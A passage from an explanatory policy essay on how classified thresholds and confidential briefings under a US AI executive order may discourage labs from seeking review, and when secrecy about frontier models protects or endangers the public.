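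Agencies' secrecy can also make labs less forthcoming. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* advises developers to expect to have to ask the government whether a model is covered, because the threshold is classified. Asking itself reveals something, so a lab can't privately find out whether its model is covered before deciding whether to talk to the government. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry fears that companies outside the briefings may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. In the invented example, managers who can't estimate the chance of a block may assume it is high. Publishing the rules might persuade more labs to come forward, even if officials became no more lenient.

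Some secrecy protects the public. When labs find a weakness in encryption, it makes sense to tell defenders first and everyone else once the defenders have had time to prepare. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its December warning sooner than even the companies had expected, so in that case an intelligence agency did not prolong the secrecy. But officials can time the disclosure of an encryption weakness by progress on the fix, and a model that automates AI research has no such fix. Unless someone sets a date or condition for disclosure in advance, a confidential briefing about such a model could stay confidential until the model or one of its successors causes an accident that nobody can hide.
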